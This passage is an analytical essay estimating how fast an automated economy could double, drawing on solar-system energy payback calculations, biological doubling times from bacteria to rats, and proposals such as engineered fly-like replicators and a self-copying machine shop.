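A reader of Forethought's note thought Davidson and Hadshar had underestimated how long robots would take to double. The reader cited a review that put solar payback at one to four years, and argued that this "imposes a hard limit" on a solar-powered factory, which would need at least a year to copy itself. The reader used a study of a turbine in Brazil to put the minimum for a wind-powered factory at half a year. The reader added that aluminium smelters and chip plants can't tolerate long shutdowns, so a factory would also need a lot of energy storage, and estimated that copying it would take years.

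The limit is real, but the reader set the minimum doubling time a little too high, because a fleet that pools its output could double in about eight months. The limit also applies only to an economy that has given up fossil fuels. In Binder's tables, current American electricity generation has a payback time of only about a month. An automated economy could grow faster by burning gas, though Binder expects the carbon emissions to become enormous long before the fuel runs out.

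Another commenter replied that physics doesn't require solar payback to take a year, since duckweed, a floating plant that also runs on sunlight, can double in a few days. The commenter wrote that the one-year limit might hold for current panels, but not for the best technology possible.

The first reader mostly agreed. Physical limits on how much sunlight a cell can turn into electricity prevent panels from becoming many times more efficient, so a much shorter payback would have to come from using less energy to make them. The reader expected fragility to limit how far this could go, because a panel too thin to survive a windstorm is no use.

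Duckweed collects sunlight and copies itself within days, but it doesn't generate electricity, store power overnight or send it to a steelworks, so it is only weak evidence of how soon an energy system could return the energy spent on it. A better test is to design a complete power system that takes as little energy as possible to build, and add up that energy.

### Binder's minimal solar system

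Binder does this in the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion*. He assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering progress, but no molecular machinery or other speculative technology.

Binder's main saving comes from making everything last one year instead of 25. An ordinary panel is heavy because it has to survive decades of weather. Stucki and colleagues assume a sheet of glass 3.2 millimetres thick, which weighs about 8 kilograms per square metre. Binder's whole panel weighs 100 grams per square metre. It is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples.

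The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer only needs to be half a micrometre thick. One layer captures visible light and the other captures the infrared that passes through it. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 MJ, half of it for the plastic.

Binder expects sunlight at a sunny site to average 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts a quarter of it to electricity, and dirt, heat and other losses reduce that output by a fifth, to 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, the panel returns the energy spent on it in a little over a day.

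The rest of the system takes much longer to return the energy spent on it. Copper cables collect the current, converters raise its voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it to the factories. Binder chooses iron-air batteries to store electricity for the night. They turn iron ore into iron as they charge, and the iron rusts as they discharge. They waste almost half the electricity they take in, so the system needs about a third more panels. But the ore costs almost nothing, and lithium-ion batteries would need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

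The table shows how long the whole system takes to return the energy used to build it, based on the energy that today's industrial processes need to make each material.

| Distance to the factories | Without storage | With storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

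Adding batteries lengthens the payback time when power is transmitted over short distances but shortens it over long ones. Without batteries, a power line must carry the midday peak and is idle at night, so it needs about two and a half times as much metal to deliver the same average power with the same losses.

Of the 10.4-day payback time at 1,000 kilometres, the panels account for 1.8 days, the batteries for 2.0 and the electrical equipment for 6.6, nearly all of which is for the long-distance line. Better panels would therefore make little difference, and moving the factories closer to the panels would help far more. Even if the film were half as efficient as Binder hopes, payback would take only about two days longer.

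More efficient smelters and chemical plants would also shorten the payback time, but thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore and other raw materials into finished materials. At that minimum, the same system would return the energy spent on it in 3.4 days. The best plants already make iron and aluminium with about twice the minimum energy, and decades of effort have hardly improved on that.

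### Adding the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would let the system double in about a week. But that figure leaves out the energy needed to build more smelters and workshops as the system grows.

Binder calculates a breakeven time for each type of plant, which is how long the plant must run before the energy used to make its products equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build (a terajoule is a million MJ). In a year it makes 810 tons of metal, which takes 62 terajoules to produce, so the cell breaks even in about 16 days.

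A fast-growing system can't spread the energy used to build its smelting cells over many years of output, just as a robot fleet can't spread the cost of its factories over ten years of sales. If output grows by a fraction g each day, the stock of smelting cells has to grow by the same fraction. Building a cell takes as much energy as the cell uses in 16 days of smelting, so adding the new cells multiplies the energy needed for smelting by 1 + 16g.

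Smelting accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days. Multiplying them by 1 + 16g adds 2.97 × 16 × g days, or about 46g. Binder does the same for 36 processes. The table gives some of the largest, with products calculated before rounding.

| Process | Direct energy (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Silicon power devices | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
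| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| Battery catalyst | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 |
| Everything else | 6.5 | – | 46 |
| Total | 10.4 | – | 154 |

With the factories included, the payback time is 10.4 + 154g days. The growth rate is still one divided by the payback time, so

g(10.4 + 154g) = 1

Solving the quadratic gives g = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, and a doubling time of 13 days. At that rate the factories add about 8 days to the payback time, bringing it to nearly 19 days.

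The factory term changes which products matter. Silicon power devices, the switches in the converters, take about 1 percent of the direct energy but account for 11 percent of the 154. Chip plants take a lot of energy to build relative to the energy that passes through them, so they matter much more in a fast-growing fleet.

Delays raise the doubling time from 13 days to 16. Most materials spend a day or two in processing and installation, partly because a new solar field can't deliver anything until sunrise. Binder assumes that most plants take two to three weeks to build, and that those with furnaces take up to five because furnace linings crack if they heat up too fast. These figures assume neighbouring sites, so moving materials farther would add to the delays.

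Two to three weeks is extremely fast for a factory, but slower construction would lengthen the doubling time less than proportionally, because the energy for the panels and lines isn't held up by construction. The same calculation would give a doubling time of about 33 days if every plant took six months to build, and about seven weeks if every plant took a year, as many do now.

### What could go wrong with the design

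The system is only a design. Nobody has deployed perovskite cells of this kind at scale, and the best ones in laboratories convert 28 percent of the light, not far above the 25 percent that Binder assumes for mass-produced film. Published research supports part of the energy saving. According to *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment*, two-layer perovskite cells without silicon need nearly six times less energy to make than two-layer cells with it. But a sixfold saving on an ordinary panel would cut payback only from a year to two months. The rest of Binder's saving comes from removing the glass, frame and mountings, and the reader's worry about windstorms applies to their removal.

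Binder allows 11 grams of staples per square metre to hold the film down, and only a field trial could show whether that is enough. Even if sturdier panels took ten times as much energy to make as he estimates, the system's payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 26. With the same factories, the system would still double in about three weeks, not counting delays.

The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Relying on it is a fairly small risk, because Binder says that simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency only from about 55 percent to 50.

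The factory numbers are probably the weakest. Claude helped with the whole design, and Binder used Claude to work out the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and how quickly robots could build one. He uses the input-output tables to compare the results with present-day industry. The energy needed to build most of the plants, relative to what passes through them, ranges from a sixth of the figure for their modern counterparts to about the same. For trucks it is about a nineteenth, because the new ones would run around the clock.

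Binder's best check uses today's factories in the calculation instead, which raises the doubling time from 13 days to 32. That is still a small fraction of the year or so that ordinary solar panels need just to return the energy spent on making them. The exact figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but doubling within a few months looks like a much safer estimate.

### Whether robots and chips could keep up

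Like any single industry's payback time, the 13-day figure is only a lower limit on the economy's doubling time. Binder's equation does not include the machine tools needed to make more machine tools, or the robots needed to make more robots.

The input-output tables give an idea of how much energy payback times matter with present technology. When Binder makes energy free and leaves every other industry as it is, the growth rate rises from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, and the economy doubles in five and a half months instead of seven. No solar design, however light, could do better than free energy, so shortening the doubling time to two weeks would require similar improvements in steelmaking, machine tools and everything else.

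Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less confident about vehicles, robots and chips, which need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. One can use chemistry to estimate the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium, but there is no comparable calculation for a robot's hand or a chipmaking machine.

If those industries limited the economy to one doubling a year, a power system like Binder's would need only about 4 percent of its output to double each year and replace worn-out panels.

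## How fast living things multiply and what limits them

Living things have copied themselves for billions of years, while self-copying factories and stapled-down solar films are still only proposals. Some bacteria can double in under ten minutes, while rats take about six weeks, more than 6,000 times as long. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats to guess how fast robots might eventually multiply. The value of that comparison depends on what the biological figures measure and what sets them.

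### Measured doubling times

The table gives roughly the fastest growth known for each organism in good conditions.

| Organism | Doubling time | What doubles | Food and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | 9.4 minutes | Cell mass and number | Digested protein, yeast extract and salt |
| *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes | Cell mass and number | Rich broth |
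| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973, a cyanobacterium | 1.9 hours | Cell mass, judged by cloudiness | Minerals, strong light, 3% carbon dioxide |
| *Wolffia*, a duckweed | 1–2 days | Plant mass | Light, carbon dioxide, dissolved minerals |
| *Drosophila melanogaster*, a fruit fly | 4 days | Number of flies | Usually sugar, cornmeal and yeast |
| *Rattus norvegicus*, the brown rat | 6 weeks | Number of rats | As much feed as they can eat |

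The *Vibrio* figure comes from *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*, which describes the species as the fastest-growing harmless bacterium on record. According to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality on Vibrio*, doublings in under ten minutes have mostly occurred in rich broths and for short periods. The *E. coli* figure comes from Mehta and Kondev's *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), and the rat figure is an estimate by Forethought.

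When microbes grow steadily, their average cell size stays the same, so counting cells and weighing them give the same doubling time. Researchers often measure how cloudy the culture is instead. *Adjustments to Photosystem Stoichiometry and Electron Transfer Proteins* did this every five minutes. A newborn rat adds one to the count long before it weighs as much as its mother, so the number and total mass of rats grow at the same rate only once the population's mix of ages has settled.

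Food strongly affects how fast microbes multiply. *E. coli* in broth takes in ready-made amino acids, the building blocks of protein, while a cyanobacterium has to use light to build everything from carbon dioxide, water and minerals. The strain in the table doubled in 1.9 hours at 41 °C, with about 70 times as much carbon dioxide as ordinary air, according to *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis*. A more commonly used cyanobacterium doubles in five to six hours even with extra carbon dioxide, according to *Toward Sustainability*.

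The duckweed figure is also a best case. *Structural and functional properties of bacterial communities associated with rootless duckweed* gives a doubling time of one to two days, but the growth rates it quotes, 0.155 to 0.559 per day, imply 1.2 to 4.5 days. *Duckweed (Wolffia globosa, Wolffia arrhiza, and Lemna minor) as novel therapeutic food*, which treats duckweed as a crop, gives four to five days.

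### Why a bacterium takes 20 minutes

A cell has to copy nearly everything in it before it divides, and much of that is protein. Ribosomes make protein by joining amino acids into chains. If the cell is short of some other machine, such as a pump that brings in food, its ribosomes can make more pumps. Making more ribosomes doesn't solve a ribosome shortage in the same way, because the cell then has to copy those ribosomes too before it divides.

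The protein in one *E. coli* ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids. Estimates of how long a ribosome takes to make that much protein differ because they assume different speeds. BioNumbers' *Rule of thumb for fastest theoretical replication time* assumes 15 amino acids a second and gets about 8 minutes, while *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* assumes 21 a second and gets 6 minutes. The commonly quoted 7 minutes corresponds to about 18 amino acids a second.

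This figure of about seven minutes is a payback time, so the factor of 0.69 applies here too, though biologists usually treat the figure as the shortest possible doubling time. A ribosome contains about 55 different proteins, and making an average one takes only about eight seconds. Thousands of ribosomes can divide up the work and make complete sets of proteins continuously, so the first new ribosome can be ready in less than seven minutes. If assembly took no time, a cell made only of ribosomes could double in about 5 minutes.

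*E. coli* takes four times as long because its ribosomes also have to make all its other proteins. If ribosomes make up a share φ of the cell's protein, and copying one takes 7 minutes, then

doubling time = 0.69 × 7/φ minutes

To double in 20 minutes, a cell needs about a quarter of its protein to be ribosomal (φ ≈ 1/4), which is close to what biologists measure in fast-growing *E. coli*. On better food, cells have a larger share of ribosomes and grow faster, and the relationship is roughly linear except when growth is slow, according to *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost*.

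*E. coli*'s 20-minute doubling time is about three times the limit, and whether that counts as close is partly a matter of taste. BioNumbers describes *E. coli* as "exceedingly close" to the limit, while *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization* describes the limit as far from reached.

In *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* (2023), Abner, Šverns and colleagues calculated how the minimum doubling time of a simplified cell rises as the cell gains parts.

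| What the model cell contains | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Ribosomal protein only | 6 minutes |
| Also the enzymes that make amino acids | 16 minutes |
| Also RNA and the machinery that makes it | 19 minutes |
| Also a membrane, its proteins and an energy supply | 41 minutes |
| Also DNA | 41 minutes |
| A complete cell in rich broth | 16 minutes |

The minimum doubling time depended mainly on how many kinds of component the cell had to make, and much less on how many copies of each it contained. A cell with twice as many ribosomes has twice as many to copy, but also twice as many to do the copying. An extra kind of enzyme, however, takes up the ribosomes' time without making any protein itself. Broth shortened the minimum from 41 minutes to 16 because it supplied building blocks that the cell would otherwise have needed enzymes to make. Real cells are mostly slower, partly because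 they contain many things that copying doesn't strictly require.

About two-thirds of a ribosome's mass is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. A different machine, RNA polymerase, makes this RNA. Ribosomes make the polymerase, so the two depend on each other in the same way as the robots and machine tools in the two-industry economy. Klumpp's *Speed Limit for Cell Growth* describes the resulting limit, which Sarah Kostinski and Shlomi Reuveni worked out. The doubling time can't be shorter than the geometric mean of the time a ribosome takes to make its share of polymerase and the time a polymerase takes to make one ribosome's RNA. Kostinski and Reuveni also found that ribosomes with twice as much RNA as protein, like those of *E. coli*, allow the fastest growth.

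The cell can add polymerases, but they need genes to read. *E. coli* has seven sets of ribosomal RNA genes, and each can start about one new RNA copy a second. At the fastest growth rates, the cell uses them at nearly full capacity. Replication and division together take about 70 minutes, so a cell that divides every 20 minutes has to start new copies of its DNA before it has finished the old ones. This gives it extra copies of the ribosomal RNA genes, because most of them are near the region where replication begins, and the cell has about 11 copies of that region on average.

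According to *Is faster always better?*, *Vibrio natriegens* has at least 13 sets of these genes, which probably helps explain its speed. To double in 9.4 minutes with ribosomes no faster than those of *E. coli*, it would need about half of its protein to be ribosomes.

Some other chemistry might be faster still. Mehta and Kondev tried to derive a minimum doubling time from the fundamental constants of physics, but the answer depends almost entirely on the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react. The minimum is 8 minutes for a typical barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, 10 seconds for 0.4, and over 3,000 years for 1.0. So the 5 to 8 minutes is a limit for ribosomes as they are, and we can't tell much from physics alone about how much faster a different machine could be.

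### Daughters and generation time

Animals can't start reproducing minutes after birth, so their growth depends on how long a generation takes. Let R₀ be the average number of daughters that a newborn female leaves, counting females that die young, and let T be the generation time. Every T days the population becomes R₀ times as large, so exp(rT) = R₀, where r is the growth rate per day. Therefore

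r = ln(R₀)/T

and the doubling time is 0.69/r, or 0.69 × T/ln(R₀).

In the laboratory, the common fruit fly has a generation time of 21.3 days and an R₀ of 38. The natural logarithm of 38 is 3.64, so the growth rate is 0.17 per day and the population doubles in about 4 days.

Forethought's six-week doubling time for rats implies a growth rate of 0.0165 per day. If a generation takes 150 days, each female has to leave exp(0.0165 × 150), or about 12, surviving daughters to grow at that rate. The next table compares having twice as many daughters with reproducing in half the time.

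| | Fruit fly | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time now | 4.0 days | 42 days |
| With twice as many surviving daughters | 3.4 days | 33 days |
| With half the generation time | 2.0 days | 21 days |

Reproducing sooner helps much more than having more daughters, because the growth rate is the logarithm of the number of surviving daughters divided by the generation time. To match the effect of halving the generation time, each fly would need 38 × 38 surviving daughters, or more than 1,400, instead of 38. Cutting the generation time by a tenth, about two days, speeds up doubling as much as having 50 percent more daughters.

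Animals that have very few young are an exception, because halving the generation time speeds growth more than doubling the number of daughters only if R₀ is greater than 2. A species whose females leave 1.2 daughters each is barely growing, and one more daughter per female would speed its growth a great deal.

Laboratory results fit this pattern. In two experiments on the spotted-wing drosophila, a fruit pest related to the common fruit fly, R₀ was 28 in one and 240 in the other, with generation times of roughly a month in both. The flies with the higher R₀ left almost nine times as many daughters, but their growth rate was only 50 percent higher, at 0.18 per day compared with 0.12. *Cry1C rice doesn’t affect the ecological fitness of rice brown planthopper* gives an example of the effect of delay. Planthoppers in one group left 93 daughters each with a generation time of 22.6 days, while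 those in another left 152 with a generation time of 25.3 days. Both groups grew at 0.20 per day because the longer generation time, a difference of less than three days, offset the 64 percent increase in daughters.

The simple formula treats all the daughters as if they were born at once. UBC course notes call it approximate for that reason, since it assumes that generations don't overlap. The exact growth rate is the value of r that solves the Euler-Lotka equation,

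Σ exp(−rx) × l(x) × m(x) = 1

where l(x) is the chance that a newborn female survives to age x and m(x) is the number of daughters she has at that age. The factor exp(−rx) makes a late daughter count for less, because the population has grown in the meantime and she is a smaller addition to it. Many life tables, including the one in *Threshold temperatures and thermal requirements of black soldier fly Hermetia illucens*, solve this equation first and then define T so that the simple formula holds exactly.

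The exact equation allows a rough check on the six-week doubling time. *A Two-Year Ecological Study of Norway Rats (Rattus norvegicus)* estimates that females in the Brazilian city of Salvador bear 79 young a year. If half are daughters, each has her first litter at three months and none ever dies, the equation reduces to r × exp(90r) = 0.108. This has the same form as the construction-lag formula for robots, with the three months before the first litter as the lag. The solution is r = 0.019 per day, so the population would double in about five weeks. Six weeks therefore looks reasonable for a well-fed population in which a few rats die.

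### Why larger organisms multiply more slowly

From microbes to mammals, larger species generally have lower maximum growth rates. Curves fitted to many species usually come out close to

r ∝ M^(−1/4)

where M is body mass, so a species 10,000 times as heavy grows about a tenth as fast. A 300-gram rat weighs about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as much as an *E. coli* cell. The formula predicts that it should take about 4,200 times as long to double, and by the figures above it takes about 3,000 times as long.

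That is surprisingly good agreement over such a range, but the rule is much less reliable for any particular pair of species. A rat is about 300,000 times as heavy as a fruit fly, so it should take 23 times as long to double. It takes only about 10 times as long, perhaps because rats are warm-blooded and their chemistry runs faster. *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in half the time *E. coli* needs, though the two are not very different in size. A table in the University of Texas' *Population Growth and Regulation* gives a growth rate of 1.24 per day for *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism far larger than a bacterium, and about 60 for *E. coli*, a bigger gap than their sizes would suggest.

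The most common explanation is energy. An animal's total energy use rises roughly as M^(3/4), where M is its body mass, so the power available per gram falls roughly as M^(−1/4). With less power, each gram takes longer to build another gram. The reason energy use follows this rule is less certain. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, the biophysicist Chris Kempes described work from the late 1990s in which Geoffrey West, Brian Enquist and Jim Brown traced such patterns to the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply a body's cells.

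Forethought's simpler explanation is that small things have more surface for their volume, so they can absorb more material per gram. This matters for single cells but doesn't quite match the measured exponent, because surface per gram falls as M^(−1/3) for bodies of the same shape, which is steeper than the fitted curve. Large animals also get around the problem with lungs and intestines, which fold a large surface into a small space.

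Larger species also multiply more slowly because their generations are longer. If a body adds mass in proportion to M^(3/4), the time it needs to reach full size grows as M^(1/4), and it can't breed until it is nearly full size. A large species could have more young, but this compensates poorly because the population growth rate rises only with the logarithm of their number. In *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals and their application*, Hone, Duncan and Forsyth estimate a mammal's maximum population growth rate from the age at which females first reproduce. The relationship they use doesn't depend on how closely related the species are, which is decent evidence that late maturity itself slows population growth, whatever causes the delay.

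Among bacteria, by contrast, larger cells grow faster, up to a point, Kempes told Carroll. In the smallest cells, DNA takes up about half the volume, and repairs use almost all the energy, which leaves little for growth. Growth speeds up with size until the cells would need more ribosomes than could fit inside them, a limit Kempes and his colleagues call the ribosome catastrophe. The few bacteria above that size grow slowly. So do the larger, more complex cells of organisms like *Paramecium*, and among those, bigger cells grow more slowly.

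### Growth in nature

None of the rates in the first table can last. An *E. coli* cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and at one doubling every 20 minutes its descendants would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours. In a flask, they run out of food or pollute the broth with their waste long before that.

The simplest model of this, the logistic equation, multiplies the maximum growth rate by 1 − N/K, where N is the size of the population and K is the largest number that the food and space can support. Rats that double in six weeks with plenty of room would have a doubling time of 12 weeks at half of K and 14 months at nine-tenths of K. According to the UBC notes, even a new population never quite reaches its theoretical maximum growth rate, though it may come close early on.

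Wild populations usually grow far more slowly than they could. If the rats of Salvador had doubled every six weeks over the two years of the study, their numbers would have grown more than 150,000-fold. But their numbers showed no significant difference between seasons, although the females were bearing young at a very high rate. When a population is steady, each female leaves on average one daughter who survives to replace her, however many she bears. R₀ is then 1, so its logarithm and the growth rate are both zero. *On rate of increase (r)* likewise reports average growth rates not significantly different from zero for wild rabbits, foxes and house mice in Australia.

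Predators are only part of what limits population growth. Moller and Craig (1987), in *The population ecology of Rattus exulans on Tiritiri Matangi Island*, studied Pacific rats on a small New Zealand island with no predators. The females bred for only three months a year, producing two or three litters of about seven. If every rat had survived, the population would have grown to 8 to 12 times its size in a season. Instead, it peaked in late summer or autumn and then declined.

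Scarce food can make bacteria multiply as slowly as large animals. Mehta and Kondev estimate that microbes living on traces of nitrite take about six weeks to double, about as long as well-fed rats do. For bacteria deep in the ocean crust, which depend on extremely dilute hydrogen, they estimate a doubling time of one to a hundred years.

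## Whether biological speeds carry over to machines

With enough food and space, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in weeks. Binder estimates that an automated economy using present production methods would take about a year to double. Several writers expect better technology to close much of that gap. They point out that organisms are physical systems that gather energy and materials and build copies of themselves, so it must be physically possible for things with bodies and nervous systems to double within days. Machines able to rebuild an economy might therefore eventually double that fast too.

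Shulman made this argument to 80,000 Hours using cyanobacteria, duckweed and fruit flies. He said flies can multiply a hundredfold in weeks, and that each new fly has a working body and a tiny nervous system. In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours wrote that since some complex organisms copy themselves in days, a few months for a machine economy to do so "could be a conservative estimate". Shulman based his own estimate of months at least as much on the prices of chips and robots and the energy payback of solar panels as on biology.

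### Flies, rats and people

Davidson and Hadshar looked for the fastest-reproducing organisms with brains, which let animals adjust their behavior to what they sense. They set aside bacteria, some of which double faster than any animal, because they doubt that anything so simple could go on to build complex machines. They chose fruit flies, then added rats as a more conservative example because flies are weak and not very clever. They calculate that flies could double in about one day, assuming that every egg survives and each female lays 100 eggs a day. The laboratory figure is about four days.

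Whether a replicator can make anything besides itself may matter more than whether it has a brain. In a footnote to Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar concede that flies may be unable to follow arbitrary instructions, because nobody can write a program that a fly's brain would run. But a robot doesn't need to carry its own controller, since an AI in a data centre could direct it by radio. Bacteria are better than flies at making other products. Drug companies already insert a human gene into *E. coli* so that the bacteria make insulin.

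Using rats instead of flies makes the estimated doubling time about ten times longer, but neither animal can do industrial work such as smelting iron. Humans are the only animals known to have built an industrial economy. Wiblin put the fastest human population growth at about 4 percent a year, which means doubling every 17 years. Shulman replied that people spend years learning what a robot could copy as software. Copying would remove many of those 17 years, but we can't work out from biology how many would be left. The animal comparison therefore gives a doubling time between a day and 17 years, depending on how capable one thinks the animal must be.

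### What an existence proof shows

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving one example of it. A fly population that doubles in four days shows that physics allows bodies and nervous systems to multiply that fast.

Shulman used biology in roughly this way when he discussed solar power. Panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now. He thought another tenfold improvement or so, with factories and panels designed for fast growth, could bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month. The biological examples were his reason for thinking this is physically possible, but they don't show whether engineers will find the improvement.

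Forethought's note went further and called days or weeks an "upper bound" on how fast robots could double. A commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and compared this to treating the speed of a cheetah as an upper limit for robots. One of the note's authors agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. (The note itself makes the commenter's point elsewhere, where it argues that evolution is a blind search and is unlikely to have reached the physical limits of bodily ability.)

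Plenty of evidence shows that evolution has left room for improvement. Shulman pointed out that plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Much of the open ocean is nearly barren because nutrients sink, and organisms can't cooperate to build a pump that would bring them back up. Breeders have also produced chickens that far outweigh wild adults within six weeks of hatching. The chickens are weaker evidence, because a six-week-old bird is still months from laying an egg, so a flock can't double nearly as fast as a bird gains weight. Farmers also bring the birds all their food.

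The author who gave up the "upper bound" also rejected the commenter's alternative, that machines could certainly do at least as well as flies. Doubling quickly isn't enough if the thing that doubles can't make the rest of the economy. The limit for machines could be faster doubling than flies manage, because engineers might outdo evolution, or slower, because rebuilding an economy might be harder than building flies. This seems right, so the biological figures are a rough guess at the limit and could err in either direction.

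Biological replication shows that certain speeds are physically possible, but not when machines might reach them. In an online discussion of a scenario for the coming decades, one participant expected a robot economy comparable to grass within a year or two of very capable AI, though without much confidence. The participant read the scenario as keeping doubling times near one year for decades. The scenario's author had argued that even very intelligent AIs would sometimes have to run expensive experiments. Both could accept that grass is physically possible. They disagreed about how much physical trial and error machines would need to match it, which the existence of grass does not help to answer.

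### Food and products

None of the organisms in the argument can both live on raw materials and move things around. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, so they resemble factories that receive finished parts more than factories that start from ore. Duckweed and cyanobacteria start from raw materials, but they have no muscles or brains.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because fast-growing plants could feed the animals. Suppose rats could live on duckweed alone. A rat eats roughly 20 grams of dry food a day, and duckweed that doubles every two days grows at a rate of 0.35 per day. About 60 grams of duckweed, by dry weight, could therefore feed one rat and still grow as fast as the rat population. The rats and the duckweed would together double in six weeks, given enough space, water and minerals.

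Organisms and robots also differ in what they produce, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Rats and duckweed only make more of themselves. Their chemistry works in water at moderate temperatures, and no organism smelts aluminium, sends power down a cable or etches a computer chip. Davidson and Hadshar themselves require the replicators to be able to make the machines that make all the other machines in a modern economy, and the speed at which flies multiply is not evidence that anything can do that in days.

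One reply is that an advanced economy might not need much metal. Davidson and Hadshar note that the human body does everything a humanoid robot is supposed to do and consists mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other abundant elements. But the AI running this economy would use chips, so at least one very demanding industry, chipmaking, would have to grow along with the bodies, unless computers could also be grown biologically.

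The other reply is that small replicators could multiply first and then build the larger machines. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the replicators might have instincts that switch them from copying to building, or might take instructions from AI. Growing a billionfold would take 30 doublings, or four months if each took four days. The total time would then depend mainly on how long the replicators needed to build the first steelworks and chip plants, which the biological figures don't cover.

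### Engineered flies and nanotechnology

A reader of Forethought's note proposed a way to take that step. It starts with 1,000 fly-like creatures weighing a milligram each, with DNA designed by AI. If they double every two days, they reach a billion tons after about 50 doublings, or 100 days. They then merge, through something like metamorphosis, into 10 billion workers of 100 kilograms each, which build ordinary mines and factories.

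At the four-day doubling time of laboratory flies, the growth would take 200 days, which makes little difference. Feeding the flies would be awkward, because half of the billion tons would be added in the last four days. Rice farming leaves about a billion tons of straw in the world's fields each year, so there might be enough raw material. But someone would have to collect it in advance, and the flies would have to be able to digest it.

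One of the note's authors was more worried about the merging. Metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal, and the author knew of no case in which it joined millions of animals. The author also asked how the creatures would find out what the economy needed. Another commenter thought that designing them would require an AI so strong that the speed of industrial growth would no longer be an interesting question. The proposer replied that fast, accurate simulations of biology should be enough, even for researchers of roughly human ability.

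That reply depends on simulations that work for organisms unlike any that exist. Some faults in an engineered creature would appear only after weeks or months of life, so finding them by experiment would be slow. The two-day doubling is the best-supported part of the proposal, and the hard parts are designing the creatures beforehand and merging them afterwards.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the last stage of industrial growth to be nanotechnology, in which machines of roughly molecular size build a very wide range of things. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a similar last stage, which they call atomically precise manufacturing, and the case for weekly doubling times.

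Cells already contain machines of this size. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. The page also says the line between biotechnology and nanotechnology is blurry and depends partly on how closely a design resembles existing biology and whether it works only in water.

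Biological speeds are also a better guide to designs that are closer to biology. A modified bacterium would probably grow at about the usual rate for bacteria, but it could make only what cells can make. A dry molecular machine that built steel beams and circuits would be much more useful, but no organism is similar enough to show how fast it would copy itself, or whether it would work at all. Commenters on the note disagreed about whether such machines are possible. One of its authors thought small-scale biotechnology or nanotechnology might arrive before large robots became important.

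### A machine shop in a box

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), Carl Feynman tried to reach similar speeds with ordinary metalworking. His "Autofac" is a 50-kilogram metal shed about a metre across. It contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a milling machine, a lathe and about ten other tools. An AI in a distant data centre runs it. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it would build another shed with another set of tools.

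To estimate how long this would take, Feynman started with a full-sized machine shop. He took the cost of its machines, subtracted the cost of the steel in them, and treated the rest as pay for labour. The result was about a year of one machinist's work, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then made three adjustments:

- The tools are a fifth of the normal size, which makes them five times as fast.
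- The robot never sleeps or rests, so it works about four times as many hours.
- The robot is clumsier than a person, so everything takes twice as long.

One year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Each Autofac builds its copy alone, and the copy does nothing until it is finished, so here the payback time and the doubling time are the same.

Most of the gain comes from making everything smaller. Without that, the shop would take six months to copy itself. If cutters and robot arms move at the same speed but every distance is a fifth as long, each movement takes a fifth of the time. The small shop weighs 1/125 as much as the large one and produces its own weight five times as fast. After a year, one Autofac would have become about 1,000, with a total weight of 50 tons. A full-sized robot machine shop, which starts out 125 times as heavy, would have become four, weighing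 25 tons in total.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, gives the same rule for replicators in general. For a given design, the time to make a copy should be proportional to length, and therefore to M^(1/3), where M is mass. Doubling times in organisms rise a little more slowly with size, roughly as M^(1/4). A replicator 125 times lighter would copy itself 5 times as fast under the machine rule and 3.3 times as fast under the biological one.

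The physicist Richard Feynman had earlier suggested using a remote-controlled machine shop to build a quarter-size copy of itself, which would then build a copy a quarter of its own size, and so on down to molecular machinery. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* suggests that one reason nobody has tried this is a "giggle factor". People are used to factories that are much bigger than their products, so a compact machine that builds a copy of itself sounds ridiculous.

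### What doesn't shrink

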